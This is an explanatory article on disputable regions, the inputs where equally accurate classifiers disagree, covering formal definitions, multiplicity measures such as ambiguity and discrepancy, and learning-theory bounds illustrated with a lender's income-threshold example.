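# Disputable regions: where equally accurate classifiers disagree

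## What a disputable region is

In machine learning, a disputable region is the set of inputs on which at least two equally accurate classifiers from the same model family disagree. A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "approve" or "decline" for a loan applicant. Developers mostly choose among classifiers by accuracy, the share of cases a classifier gets right on data whose correct answers are already known, but several classifiers often tie. When tied classifiers disagree about an applicant, whether she gets the loan depends on which one the lender uses, and their accuracy gives the lender no reason to prefer one over another.

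Sokol, Kull, Chan and colleagues introduced the term in the 2022 preprint *Ethical and Fairness Implications of Model Multiplicity*, which they revised until July 2024 and published in the *ACM Journal on Responsible Computing* as *Cross-model Fairness*. The word "disputable" fits because someone refused parole in such a region can dispute the refusal by pointing to an equally good classifier that would have granted it. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) had already described a similar idea, separating "ambiguous regions" from unambiguous ones, where all the classifiers being compared agree.

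### A lender with one number to choose

Suppose a lender approves every applicant whose yearly income is at or above some threshold, and the threshold is the only thing it can choose. The lender has records of past borrowers, each with an income and a label, "approve" for those who repaid and "decline" for those who did not. It uses one part of the records, the training set, to fit the threshold, and another part, the validation set, only to score the result. Say the validation set holds ten people. Those with incomes of 18, 25, 31, 38 and 42 thousand are labeled "decline", and those with 50, 55, 63, 71 and 90 thousand are labeled "approve".

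A threshold of 45 gets all ten right, as does any other number above 42 and no higher than 50. The threshold is this classifier's decision boundary, the place in the input space where the answer changes, and it can be anywhere in that range without contradicting the ten labels. A new applicant who earns 46 gets the loan if the threshold is 43 but not if it is 49, though both thresholds score 100% on the ten labels. Perfect thresholds can disagree in this way about any income strictly between 42 and 50, but they all give a refusal at 42 or below and an approval at 50 or above.

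The thresholds the lender could have picked make up the model family, which is the set of classifiers that one method can produce under stated limits. Sokol and colleagues give the example of decision trees with a maximum depth of seven. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of questions, each depending on the last answer. Sokol and colleagues also allow a family to include processing steps, such as rescaling the inputs beforehand.

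A disputable region depends on the family of classifiers being considered. Equally accurate classifiers with a single threshold disagree only on incomes from 42 to 50, but a family that could make exceptions at any income would disagree on far more. The family also affects the region's shape. With two inputs, such as income and debt, a linear classifier draws a straight line, and the region consists of the slivers and wedges between equally accurate lines. Decision trees usually split on one input at a time, so their regions are made of boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Polynomial boundaries produce more convoluted shapes.

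### The formal definition

Write *F* for the model family, *X* for the space of all possible inputs, and *V* for the labelled validation set. Fix a score *s* on some measure, such as accuracy. The equal-score set contains every member of the family that reaches exactly that score:

*F*(*s*) = { *f* in *F* : the score of *f* on *V* equals *s* }

The disputable region contains every input on which two members of that set part ways:

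*D*(*s*) = { *x* in *X* : there are *f* and *g* in *F*(*s*) with *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*) }

This is the strict form, and it can be too strict for large validation sets. With thousands of cases, the accuracies of two classifiers may differ only in the third decimal, which is too little to justify preferring one. The score is also an estimate from a sample, and a slightly larger or smaller sample would have changed it. Sokol and colleagues therefore add a relaxed form with a tolerance *δ*, which admits every classifier whose score lies between *s* − *δ* and *s* + *δ*. The disputable region is then defined from this larger set in the same way.

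Relaxing the required score can only enlarge the disputable region, because the original classifiers still qualify and any added ones may disagree with them. The region is therefore hard to interpret unless the tolerance is reported with it. For the lender, a tolerance of ten percentage points around 100% admits thresholds that misclassify one of the ten people. These extend down to just above 38 and up to 55, so the disputable interval grows from 42–50 to 38–55.

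### Why a perfect score cannot reveal the region

If *f* and *g* are any two classifiers from the family, both with a perfect score, then *f*(*x*) = *y* = *g*(*x*) for every validation case *x* with label *y*. The classifiers therefore agree on *x*, so *x* lies outside the disputable region.

This proof holds for any family of classifiers and any validation set. Perfect classifiers can disagree only about people whose records match nobody's in the validation set. A developer who compares a hundred perfect classifiers on the validation data will therefore find no disagreements, whether the disputable region is tiny or covers most of the input space. If the lowest approved borrower in the lender's validation set had earned 500 instead of 50, the classifiers would still score 100%, but nearly every applicant with an ordinary income would be in the disputable region.

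Finding the disagreement requires inputs from outside the validation set, but these don't need labels. The lender can run a list of incomes through the thresholds 43 and 49 and see where the answers differ, without knowing who would repay. Sokol and colleagues call such a list a fairness validation set. It can also miss the region if none of its cases fall inside. New labels, however, shrink the region. If the lender learns that a borrower at 46 repaid and adds her to the validation set, every threshold above 46 drops out of the perfect set and the region shrinks to half its width.

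The thresholds 43 and 49 perform equally well on the validation set, but one may well be better on the whole input space. Suppose that, unknown to the lender, everyone earning 46 or more repays and nobody below does. With a threshold of 43, the lender gives loans to people earning between 43 and 46, who will default. With a threshold of 49, the lender refuses people earning between 46 and 49, who would have repaid. Only a threshold of 46 classifies everybody correctly.

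Sokol and colleagues call these the validation-based and the population-based views of multiplicity. They draw three straight lines that all classify the validation data perfectly. These lines are interchangeable on the first view and distinct on the second. But nobody can choose between classifiers by the second view because, as Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) point out in *Model Multiplicity*, developers cannot know how accurate a model is on all possible inputs and have to estimate it from the data they have. When classifiers tie on the validation set, one of them may still be the best, but the validation results don't show which.

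### Equal scores with mistakes in them

When equally accurate classifiers score below 100%, they can disagree even about cases in the validation set. For the lender, the thresholds that score exactly 90% fall into two ranges. Those above 38 and no higher than 42 approve the person at 42, who did not repay. Those above 50 and no higher than 55 decline the person at 50, who did repay. Both of these validation cases are in dispute, and so is everyone between them, because the low thresholds approve them all and the high ones decline them all. This is true even though no threshold between the two ranges scores 90%.

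Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally. A confusion table is more detailed because it records how many cases of each true class the classifier put into each category. Sokol and colleagues use one to show how much this extra detail helps. Their validation set has 50 red points for people who should get parole and 50 blue points for people who should not. Four linear classifiers each make two mistakes.

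| Classifier | Red, called red | Red, called blue | Blue, called red | Blue, called blue | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violet | 48 | 2 | 0 | 50 | 98% |
| Orange | 49 | 1 | 1 | 49 | 98% |
| First green | 50 | 0 | 2 | 48 | 98% |
| Second green | 50 | 0 | 2 | 48 | 98% |

A developer who cares about more than accuracy can tell the first three classifiers apart by their recall, the share of truly red cases that a classifier labels red. Recall is 96% for the violet classifier, 98% for the orange and 100% for the green. The two green classifiers have identical tables, so no measure computed from those tables can tell them apart. But two blue people near the border each get parole under one green classifier and stay in prison under the other.

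According to the labels, neither of those two people should have got parole, so the classifier was right about the one who stays in prison. She can still complain that it erred in her neighbour's favour when an equally accurate classifier would have erred in hers. Sokol and colleagues leave the true label out of their definition because the people affected may not appear in any labelled data. The definition therefore covers both her complaint and the more sympathetic complaint of someone who deserved parole and was refused it.

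### Counting the disagreement

The region is a set of possible inputs, many of which no living person matches. To get a number, researchers count over actual people instead. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, introduced the two usual measures. Ambiguity is the share of people on whom at least two of the compared models disagree. Discrepancy is the share whose prediction changes when one model replaces another, usually given as the maximum over the possible swaps. Three models with equal validation scores might treat five applicants like this:

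| Applicant | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | approve | approve |
| 2 | decline | approve | approve |
| 3 | approve | decline | approve |
| 4 | approve | approve | decline |
| 5 | decline | decline | decline |

The outcomes for applicants 2, 3 and 4 depend on which model is used, so ambiguity is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Replacing A with B changes the outcomes for applicants 2 and 3 only, and the other two swaps also change two outcomes each, so discrepancy is 40%. Discrepancy is lower because it counts the changes from a single replacement, whereas ambiguity counts changes from any model in the set.

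Discrepancy and ambiguity are useful to different people. A lender about to update its system can use discrepancy to see how many decisions the update could flip. Ambiguity counts everyone who could contest a decision by pointing to another equally accurate model.

Ambiguity can be much larger than discrepancy. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 people and two yes-or-no features, with 25 people for each combination. The people with exactly one of the two features are the positive ones. No linear classifier gets all four groups right, but four classifiers get three right, each misclassifying a different group. Any two of these classifiers disagree on 50 people, and each of the 100 people is classified differently by at least one of the four. Discrepancy is therefore 50% and ambiguity is 100%, even with zero tolerance. Two of the four classifiers have identical confusion tables, although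 each wrongly rejects a different group of 25 people.

Neither measure records how lopsided a split is. A person counts as ambiguous whether one model in a thousand dissents or half of them do. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes the conflict ratio to measure this. It is the share of models that disagree with the majority prediction for a person, and it ranges from 0 to one half. For applicant 2 it is one third. A related measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two models drawn at random give a person the same prediction. If the two must be different models, self-consistency for applicant 2 is also one third, since only B and C agree.

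### Which models count

The formal definition covers every classifier in the equal-score set, including those nobody has trained. Disagreement among all of them is full disagreement. A developer normally has only a handful of trained models, and disagreement among those is sampled disagreement. If the lender runs its fitting procedure three times and gets thresholds of 44, 45 and 47, the sampled disagreement covers incomes from 44 up to 47, while the full disagreement covers incomes from 42 to 50.

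Ambiguity measured on a sample of models can never exceed ambiguity over the full set, because adding a model can create a new conflict but cannot remove an old one. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, lists which measures change in only one direction as models are added. Ambiguity and discrepancy are among them, but self-consistency is not, because an extra model that agrees with the majority can make the set look more consistent.

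Nobody can list the full set for most kinds of model, but an exhaustive search exists for small decision trees. Frohnapfel and colleagues used it to see how much a sample misses. They trained 500 good trees in the ordinary way on COMPAS, a data set about whether people released from prison were arrested again within two years, and found an ambiguity of 48%. The exhaustive list of over two million trees had an ambiguity of 52%.

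That shortfall is small, but it depends on how the sample was produced. In an artificial data set where the right answer for half the cases was random, 10,000 trees fitted to the same training sample behaved much alike and badly understated the conflict. Two hundred trees, each fitted to its own random resample of the data, came much closer to the truth. A conflict found in a sample proves that the person is in dispute, but Frohnapfel and colleagues caution that when their method finds none, the sample may only have been too uniform.

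A sample also has the advantage of reflecting what developers actually build, whereas an exhaustive list gives every tree equal weight, including ones that ordinary training would hardly ever produce. The right count depends on the question. Full disagreement shows whether an equally good model exists that would have approved an applicant, while sampled disagreement estimates how likely an ordinary training run was to produce such a model, provided the sample imitates ordinary training.

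Two decision trees can look different and still classify every possible input the same way, so a large number of models does not by itself indicate disagreement. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest case, a rule that outputs yes only if two conditions both hold. One tree checks the first condition first and the other starts with the second, but both give the same output for every input.

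Such duplicates are common. For COMPAS, McTavish and colleagues found an average of about 12,800 near-best trees of at most three levels, but only about 2,100 after merging trees with identical behaviour. On a data set about accepting shopping coupons, merging reduced 666 trees to 55. Duplicates don't affect the disputable region, because one pair of disagreeing classifiers is enough to put an input inside it. For the same reason, they don't affect ambiguity or discrepancy. They can change the conflict ratio and self-consistency, because both measures count every copy.

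### The Rashomon effect and predictive multiplicity

The underlying observation is older than any of these measures. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, noted that a class of models often contains many different models with about the same minimum error, and called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses to one incident report the same facts but tell very different stories. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could yield a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error, and 100 runs of a small neural network from different random starting points produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. This troubled Breiman because a statistician who finds two good models in which different variables matter should hesitate to draw conclusions about nature from either.

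Later authors use the term Rashomon set for the members of a model family whose loss, or error, is within a chosen tolerance of the best member's. Some measure from a reference model instead. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses any model with satisfactory performance as the reference and includes those whose error on the test data is within a tolerance of the reference's. An equal-score set differs because it can be defined at any score, good or bad, and its relaxed form has an upper limit as well as a lower one. At the top score, the two kinds of set are nearly the same.

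Marx and colleagues shifted attention from explanations to the people affected by predictions. They say a prediction problem exhibits predictive multiplicity when similarly accurate models give conflicting predictions for some individuals. But they define it over the training data, which they also use to measure error. If competing models make no errors there, they all predict the same labels, so predictive multiplicity is zero by definition.

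Black and colleagues define predictive multiplicity slightly more broadly, counting conflicts in the training or the test set. They classify differences that appear at no available data point as procedural multiplicity, their term for equally accurate models that differ in their internal workings. They note that two models with different decision boundaries must disagree about some possible input, even if the data contain no such case. With the lender's thresholds at 43 and 49, one such input is an applicant earning 46. The disputable region includes her even if she is not in the data, while the narrower definitions of predictive multiplicity count her only once she is.

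## How large the region can be in theory

Learning theorists studied the disputable region long before it had that name. They start from the version space, the set of all classifiers in a family that fit every available labelled case. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, credit the idea to Mitchell's 1977 work. When the labelled cases are the validation set, the version space is the equal-score set at 100% accuracy, and its "region of disagreement" has the same formula as the disputable region in *Cross-model Fairness*.

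Theorists have proved many results about the size of the region of disagreement because they wanted to reduce the number of labels needed for learning. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) describes a method that Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed in 1994. The method goes through unlabelled examples one at a time and requests a label only when two classifiers that fit all the earlier labels disagree about the next example. The number of labels this takes depends on how fast the region of disagreement shrinks. The results about the region's size apply equally to a lender with a validation set.

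A region's size here means the share of the population inside it, which is also the probability that a randomly chosen applicant falls in it. A region can cover a wide range of incomes and still be small if hardly anyone has an income in that range.

### A hundred models fixed in advance

Suppose a lender commits to a list of *K* models before anyone looks at the validation set, and the *n* validation cases are independent random draws from the people the lender will serve. A model that is wrong about a share *ε* of those people gets one random case right with probability 1 − *ε*, and all *n* right with probability (1 − *ε*)^*n*, which is never more than e^(−*εn*). So the chance that some model on the list has an error rate above *ε* and still scores 100% is at most *K* e^(−*εn*). If the lender can live with a chance *α* of being wrong, it can set *K* e^(−*εn*) equal to *α* and solve for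 the error rate:

*ε* = ln(*K*/*α*) / *n*

With 100 models, 1,000 cases and *α* = 5%, ln(2,000) is 7.6, so *ε* is 0.76%. The lender can be 95% confident that no model with a perfect score errs on more than 0.76% of the population.

Two such models can disagree about at most 1.5% of people, because there are only two possible answers and one model must be wrong whenever they disagree. The same reasoning gives a much weaker limit on the size of the disputable region. An applicant is in the region only if at least one of these models is wrong about her. If a hundred models are each wrong about a different 0.76% of people, their mistakes cover 76% of the population.

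That figure is a sum of worst cases, and the typical figure is far lower. A model with an error rate of 0.76% has only about a 1-in-2,000 chance of scoring 100%, so a hundred such models will almost never all do so. In general, a model with error rate *ε* scores 100% on *n* cases with probability (1 − *ε*)^*n*. If it does, it adds at most *ε* to the region, so the model's expected contribution overall is at most *ε*(1 − *ε*)^*n*. This bound is largest when *ε* is about 1/*n*, and for 1,000 cases its maximum is 0.037%. A hundred candidates therefore produce a region of at most 3.7% on average.

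If every model on the list passes, the limit is lower still. When the lender fixed the list, it also fixed the group of people about whom at least one of the hundred models is wrong. All hundred models score 100% only if nobody from this group is among the 1,000 cases. If the group made up more than 0.3% of the population, that would happen less than 5% of the time. Wiener and colleagues prove a more general bound, which goes back to Littlestone and Warmuth (1986). In this case it comes to ln(1/*α*)/*n*, which doesn't depend on the number of models. A large region therefore requires a large pool of candidates, at least some of which fail.

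### Why the region can be much larger than any one disagreement

Hira, Kau and Sorrell (2024), in *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning*, give an extreme example. Suppose the population consists of 100 equally common types of people. The family contains the correct classifier and, for each type, one that is wrong about only that type. Every classifier is at least 99% accurate, and any two disagree about at most 2% of people. But for every type, one classifier disagrees with the correct one, so the region is the whole population.

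A validation set of 1,000 cases would almost certainly include every type, so it would reveal those classifiers' errors. But with 10,000 types and 10,000 slightly wrong classifiers, about 90% of the types would have no member among the 1,000 cases, so roughly 9,000 of the classifiers would score 100%. The discrepancy between them would be only about 0.02%, while ambiguity, the share of the population inside the region, would be about 90%.

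### Infinite families and the VC dimension

Counting models doesn't work for thresholds, because there are infinitely many of them. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the count with a measure of expressiveness, now called the VC dimension. A family's VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because a threshold can label one income either way, but given two incomes it cannot approve the lower and decline the higher. Intervals, which approve everyone between a lower and an upper limit, have a VC dimension of 2, because given three incomes they cannot approve the outer two and decline the middle one. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3.

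Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, states the classic result. For a family with VC dimension *d*, with probability at least 1 − *α*, every member with a perfect score on *n* cases has an error rate of at most

(2/*n*) × ( *d* log₂(2e*n*/*d*) + log₂(2/*α*) )

where e is about 2.718. With *α* at 5%, the limits look like this:

| VC dimension | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
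|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 19% | 2.6% |
| 100 | no guarantee | 18% |

The bound holds for the whole family at once, including classifiers that nobody has trained and those the lender picks after seeing the scores. Doubling it limits how much any two perfect classifiers can disagree, but doesn't limit the size of the region, because an infinite family could contain infinitely many classifiers that are each wrong about different people.

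### The disagreement coefficient

To get from error rates to the region, one needs to know how widely the mistakes of nearly correct classifiers can spread. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning*, measures this with the disagreement coefficient. Let *B*(*r*) be the set of classifiers in the family that differ from the correct one on at most a share *r* of the population. Then

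*θ* = the largest value, over all *r* > 0, of (the share of the population on which members of *B*(*r*) disagree) / *r*

If *θ* is 2, all the classifiers with an error rate of 1% or less together leave at most 2% of the population in dispute, however many classifiers there are. If *θ* is 100, they might leave everyone in dispute.

By the VC bound, all the perfect classifiers probably have error rates below some *ε*, so they all belong to *B*(*ε*). The disagreement coefficient *θ* then limits the region to at most *θ* × *ε*. The VC dimension depends only on the family, but the disagreement coefficient also depends on the population and on which classifier is correct. The same family can therefore have a small region for one lender and a very large one for another.

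### Thresholds and intervals

For thresholds, the disagreement coefficient is 2 because the threshold can be wrong in either direction. If the error rate is at most *r*, each direction puts a share *r* of the population in dispute. The table gives a limit of 3.5% for 1,000 cases, so the region is at most 7% of the population.

A direct calculation gives a much tighter estimate. A random sample of *n* validation cases splits the population into *n* + 1 gaps, each holding 1/(*n* + 1) of it on average, and the disputable region is the gap that contains the true threshold. Its expected size is about 2/(*n* + 1), twice the average, because the true threshold is more likely to fall in a large gap than in a small one. That is 2% of the population for 99 cases and 0.2% for 1,000. A lender with ten cases, like the one with incomes from 18 to 90 thousand, should expect a region of about 18%. The result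 is the same for any continuous distribution of incomes, because the region's size is the share of people in it, not its width in pounds.

Now suppose the lender approves applicants whose incomes fall within an interval, and all 99 of its validation cases are labelled "decline". Any interval that contains none of those 99 incomes correctly declines all 99 cases, so it scores 100%. Any income not among the 99 is inside some of these intervals and outside others. The region therefore includes every income except those 99, which is essentially the whole population.

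Each perfect interval is still nearly right, because it must fit inside a single gap. The average gap holds 1% of the population and the widest holds about 5%, so any two perfect intervals disagree on at most about a tenth of people. Intervals have a VC dimension of only 2, so a low VC dimension does not prevent the region from covering everyone.

The disagreement coefficient is large when the correct interval approves few people. For evenly spread incomes, Hanneke finds that it is the larger of 4 and 1/*w*, where *w* is the share of people approved. If the interval approves 30%, the coefficient is 4, because each of the two limits can be wrong in two directions. If it approves 1%, the coefficient is 100. A very narrow interval placed anywhere is then wrong about barely more than 1% of people, so slightly wrong classifiers can disagree about anyone.

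If 1% of people are approved, a random set of 99 cases contains no approved person 37% of the time, and the region then covers everyone. If the set contains even one approved case, every perfect interval must include it, so the region shrinks to the gaps around the two limits. With 99 cases, these gaps add up to about 4% of the population if approvals are reasonably common.

### Linear classifiers

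Linear classifiers can behave like thresholds or like intervals, depending on the population. In Hanneke's favourable example, people are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in *k* dimensions, and every boundary passes through the centre. Each classifier therefore approves exactly half the population, so approvals cannot be rare. The disagreement coefficient is then between (π/4)√*k* and π√*k*. For 100 inputs it lies between about 8 and 31, so classifiers that are wrong about 0.1% of people leave at most about 3% in dispute.

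In one unfavourable example, people are points on a circle and a classifier can divide them with any straight line. Even if all the validation labels are "decline", a line can cut off the arc between any two neighbouring validation cases and approve everyone on it. As with intervals, the region is everything except the validation cases.

Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, shows that if the population has heavy tails, meaning that extreme cases are fairly common, the coefficient can grow quickly as the error rate *ε* falls, even for boundaries through the centre. The analysis covers three or more inputs, rescaled to have an average of zero and equal spread in every direction. For light tails, including the bell curve, the coefficient grows only with the logarithm of 1/*ε*. For heavier tails, it can grow as a power of 1/*ε*. With three inputs this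 is the cube root, which is 10 when *ε* is 0.1%, before a constant factor. For the heaviest tails, it can grow as 1/*ε* itself, and then the bound on the region stays near 100% no matter how accurate the classifiers are.

Heavy tails matter because a few extreme cases can pull the average away from where most people are. The boundary still has to pass through the average, but it can now cut off just a small part of the population, as the line did with the circle.

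### Decision trees

*Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues, January 2026) gives the first explicit bound on the disagreement coefficient of decision trees. Earlier work had shown only that the coefficient is finite for trees on evenly spread inputs. The bound is of order (ln *N*)^*h*, where *N* is the number of people in the data and *h* is the maximum depth of the tree. It holds if no path through the tree tests the same feature twice and the people fill a regular grid of feature values.

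The bound is useful mainly for shallow trees. With 10,000 people, ln *N* is 9.2, so the formula gives a coefficient of about 85 for a tree of depth two, ignoring the constant factor. At depth five it gives about 66,000, but the coefficient for 10,000 people can never exceed 10,000. The bound is therefore uninformative at depth five, and also at depth seven, the example in *Cross-model Fairness*.

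Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also show that neither condition can be dropped. If a tree may test income twice, it can test for an income of at least 46 thousand and then for one of at most 46 thousand, and approve only the people who earn exactly that. Suppose 10,000 people fill a grid of 100 incomes by 100 debts, and the correct answer is to decline everyone. Each tree of this kind misclassifies 1% of people, but there is one for every income, so together they put everyone in dispute and the coefficient is at least 100. For any data set of distinct people, the coefficient grows at least as fast as *N*^(1/*m*), where *N* is the number of people and *m* is the number of features. Ordinary tree-fitting programs let a tree test a feature more than once, so this is the usual situation. With twenty features and 10,000 people, though, *N*^(1/*m*) is less than 2, so the result guarantees a large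 coefficient only when there are few features.

The coefficient can be larger without the grid. Suppose the features rise together, as income and tax paid roughly do, so that everyone lies on a diagonal line. A tree can then pick out any one person by testing whether her income is at least a certain amount and her tax is at most a certain amount, using each feature only once. Trees that are wrong about one person each can therefore put all *N* people in dispute, so the coefficient is *N*, the highest value possible.

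### Families that can label anything

The region is largest for families that can give any input any label, whatever they do elsewhere. It then contains everything except the validation inputs, for every population and whichever classifier is correct. If the inputs are continuous, the VC dimension is also infinite, so the limit on error rates disappears too. A classifier that is right only about the validation cases scores 100% on them, as does one that is right about everyone, though the two disagree about the rest of the population.

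Interval classifiers with perfect scores can disagree so widely that every person falls in the disputable region, even though each classifier is nearly right. If a family of classifiers can label people in any way, a perfect score gives no information about how a classifier will do on new people. Real methods can be almost this flexible, but their training procedures favour some classifiers over others, so only experiments can show how much of that flexibility they use.

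### Bounds from a few decisive cases

For many validation sets, most of the cases are redundant. If the lender with ten cases kept only the people earning 42 and 50 thousand, the same thresholds would score 100%. Wiener and colleagues call the smallest such subset the version space compression set. It never contains more than two cases for thresholds, but for intervals with only "decline" labels it contains every case, because if any case were removed, a new interval covering it would also score 100%.

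Hanneke gives a short argument that the size of the compression set limits the size of the region. If we draw *n* + 1 labelled cases and hide one at random, the hidden case is in dispute only if two classifiers that fit the other *n* disagree about it. One of the two must be wrong, so restoring the label would eliminate that classifier, and the case must belong to the compression set of the *n* + 1 cases. If that set has *c* members, the chance that we hid one of them is *c*/(*n* + 1). The expected size of the region is therefore at most the average value of *c*, divided by *n* + 1. This bound directly gives the 2/(*n* + 1) for thresholds, and it allows the full 100% for intervals with no approvals.

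A lender can use the same idea to estimate the region from its own validation set. It hides each case in turn and checks whether classifiers that are perfect on the rest disagree about it. Hiding the case is necessary because classifiers that are perfect on the whole set agree on every case in it. In the example with ten incomes, when the lender hides the person at 42 thousand, thresholds between 38 and 50 thousand fit the other nine people but disagree about her. The same happens with the person at 50 thousand and nobody else. Two cases out of ten gives an estimate of 20% for a validation set of nine, which matches the formula. The check is easy for thresholds, but for richer families the lender has to search for perfect classifiers that disagree about the hidden case, which can be hard.

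The argument gives an average, and a lender may want a guarantee for the one validation set it has. Wiener and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − *α*, the region is at most

(1/*n*) × ( 10*c* ln(e*n*/*c*) + 4 ln(2/*α*) )

Unlike the disagreement coefficient, *c* depends only on the labelled cases, so the lender doesn't need to know the population or the correct classifier. Hanneke later removed the logarithm that multiplies *c*, using the fact that the region can only shrink as labelled cases accumulate. His version uses the largest compression set found at any point as they come in. For thresholds and 1,000 cases, with *α* at 5%, the original bound is 16% and the later one is 13%. The actual region is below 0.5% with the same confidence. These formulas are useful for showing how the region scales with the data, but they can greatly overestimate its size.

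Some families have a limit that holds for any population. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, define the star number as the largest number of inputs for which some classifier in the family has this property: for each input, another member of the family gives a different answer on that input and the same answer on the rest. The star number is also the maximum size of a compression set. It is 2 for thresholds, because moving the boundary past two people always flips the nearer one first. It is infinite for intervals, rectangles and linear classifiers with two or more features. For intervals, the "decline everyone" classifier has the property even with a million people, because a tiny interval can pick out any one of them.

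When the star number is infinite, some population could make the region huge, but many populations don't. Wiener and colleagues report that for linear classifiers with *k* inputs, when the population is a mixture of bell curves, each with independent inputs, the compression set grows no faster than (log *n*)^(*k* − 1). For two inputs, ten times as much data adds only a fixed number of cases to the limit. They also study rectangles, which approve a person when each input falls within its own interval. If the inputs are independent and the correct rectangle approves at least a share *λ* of people, then with probability 1 − *α* the compression set has at most (8*k*/*λ*) ln(8*k*/*α*) members, however large the validation set is. The region then shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The limit for rectangles is also larger when approvals are rare, and halving the approval rate doubles it.

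### When the assumptions fail

All the guarantees above assume that the validation cases are drawn at random from the people the lender will serve. If the population changes after validation, the region still covers the same incomes, but a different share of people may earn them. That share at most doubles if no group becomes more than twice as common. Hanneke shows that if no group's share more than doubles or falls by more than half, the disagreement coefficient changes by at most a factor of four.

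There is no such limit when the new population includes people whom the validation set could never have included. This is common in lending, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If it has never lent to anyone earning between 42 and 50 thousand, a bigger validation set of past borrowers will not fill that gap. Most of the lender's next thousand applicants might fall in the disputable region even if none of its past borrowers did.

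Noisy labels cause a different problem. Hira and colleagues point out that eliminating a classifier for a single mistake then risks eliminating the best one. Suppose the borrower earning 55 thousand loses her job and defaults, though most people on that income repay. Now no threshold scores 100%, so the version space is empty. A more flexible family of classifiers could still reach 100% by making an exception for incomes of 55 thousand. Its perfect classifiers would all decline applicants with that income, so those applicants would be outside the disputable region, even though every perfect classifier would be wrong about most of them.

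The limits also stop shrinking with more data. If the best classifier in the family has an error rate of *ν*, another with an error rate of up to *ν* + *ε* can differ from it on as much as 2*ν* + *ε* of the population, because the two might misclassify different people. The region is then at most *θ*(2*ν* + *ε*). For thresholds with a best error rate of 10%, this limit is at least 40%, however many cases the lender collects. The real region may be much smaller, but proving that would take a different argument. Methods that tolerate noise therefore keep a classifier until there is clear evidence from many cases that it is worse than another.

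The calculation for a hundred models also assumes that the lender chose them without looking at the validation set. If it adjusts each model after seeing the previous scores, it could have ended up with far more than a hundred different models. The first model doesn't depend on any score, but the second can depend on which of 1,001 possible scores the first one got, the third on the scores of the first two, and so on. Even if the lender follows a fixed rule, about 1,001^99 different models are possible, and the limit on their error rates rises from 0.76% to 69%.

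The VC bound avoids this problem because it covers every classifier in the family at once, but it requires the lender to fix the family in advance. A lender that starts with thresholds and moves to more flexible families until a classifier scores 100% has to use the VC dimension of all the families it was willing to try, taken together. This can be far higher than the VC dimension of the family it settled on.

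## Experiments on how expressiveness changes disagreement

A family of classifiers is more expressive if it can label the same inputs in more ways. In *Cross-model Fairness*, Sokol and colleagues suggest that disputable regions may become a bigger problem as families become more expressive. This is true when we consider every classifier in a family that meets a fixed required score, but it is often false for the classifiers people train, because a larger family can contain better classifiers and training may find similar ones every time.

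### From wedges to single points

The wedges between equally accurate straight lines widen with distance from the point where the lines cross, so a line's position is least certain far from the validation cases. A polynomial boundary can also bend between validation cases, which adds curved pockets to the disputable region. Decision trees that split on income at different values disagree in a strip that spans every level of debt, and further splits can cut the strip into boxes.

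A one-nearest-neighbour classifier can make much smaller exceptions. It gives each input the label of the closest training case, so a developer can change the prediction for one person by adding a training case with features nearly identical to theirs and the opposite label. The new case affects only people who are closer to it than to any other training case.

Sokol and colleagues show this with classifiers that are 99% accurate. Each classifier can get one of 100 validation cases wrong, and the developer can choose which one. Any two of these classifiers disagree on at most 2% of cases, but for every case, some of the classifiers disagree, as with the 100 types of people in the example from Hira and colleagues.

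The demonstration works only if the developer is allowed to change the training data. *Cross-model Fairness* formally defines a family as classifiers trained on one fixed data set. With the data and the distance measure fixed, there is only a single one-nearest-neighbour classifier, apart from ties. The one-nearest-neighbour family therefore has a huge disputable region if it includes classifiers trained on differently collected or cleaned data, and none if it doesn't.

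Sokol and colleagues suggest limiting such exceptions by requiring more neighbours, for example at least 42. With 42, the classifier takes a majority vote among the 42 closest training cases. If all 42 are labelled "approve", a developer needs 22 new "decline" cases to change the person's answer. Those 22 cases would also produce a "decline" for anyone with at most 20 of the original cases closer to them than the new ones. The exception therefore covers a whole region, and it lowers the score if validation cases fall there.

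Pruning has a similar effect on decision trees, because it removes branches that improve the fit for only a few training cases. For linear models, LASSO penalises the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero, so the classifier uses fewer inputs. All these restrictions can also remove real exceptions. For example, ten people who truly differ from everyone around them will always be outvoted among 42 neighbours.

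### All possible classifiers and trained classifiers

Suppose a lender moves from a small family of classifiers to a larger one that includes it. Every classifier that reached a given score is still available, so the disputable region cannot shrink. The same is true when the lender relaxes the required score.

This argument fails if the lender also raises the required score. In the example from Marx and colleagues, with four equal groups of people and two yes-or-no features, the best linear classifiers are 75% accurate and together put everyone in dispute. A two-level decision tree can classify all four groups correctly. If the required accuracy stays at 75%, everyone is still in dispute, but raising it to 100% removes all disagreement because the four groups cover every possible input.

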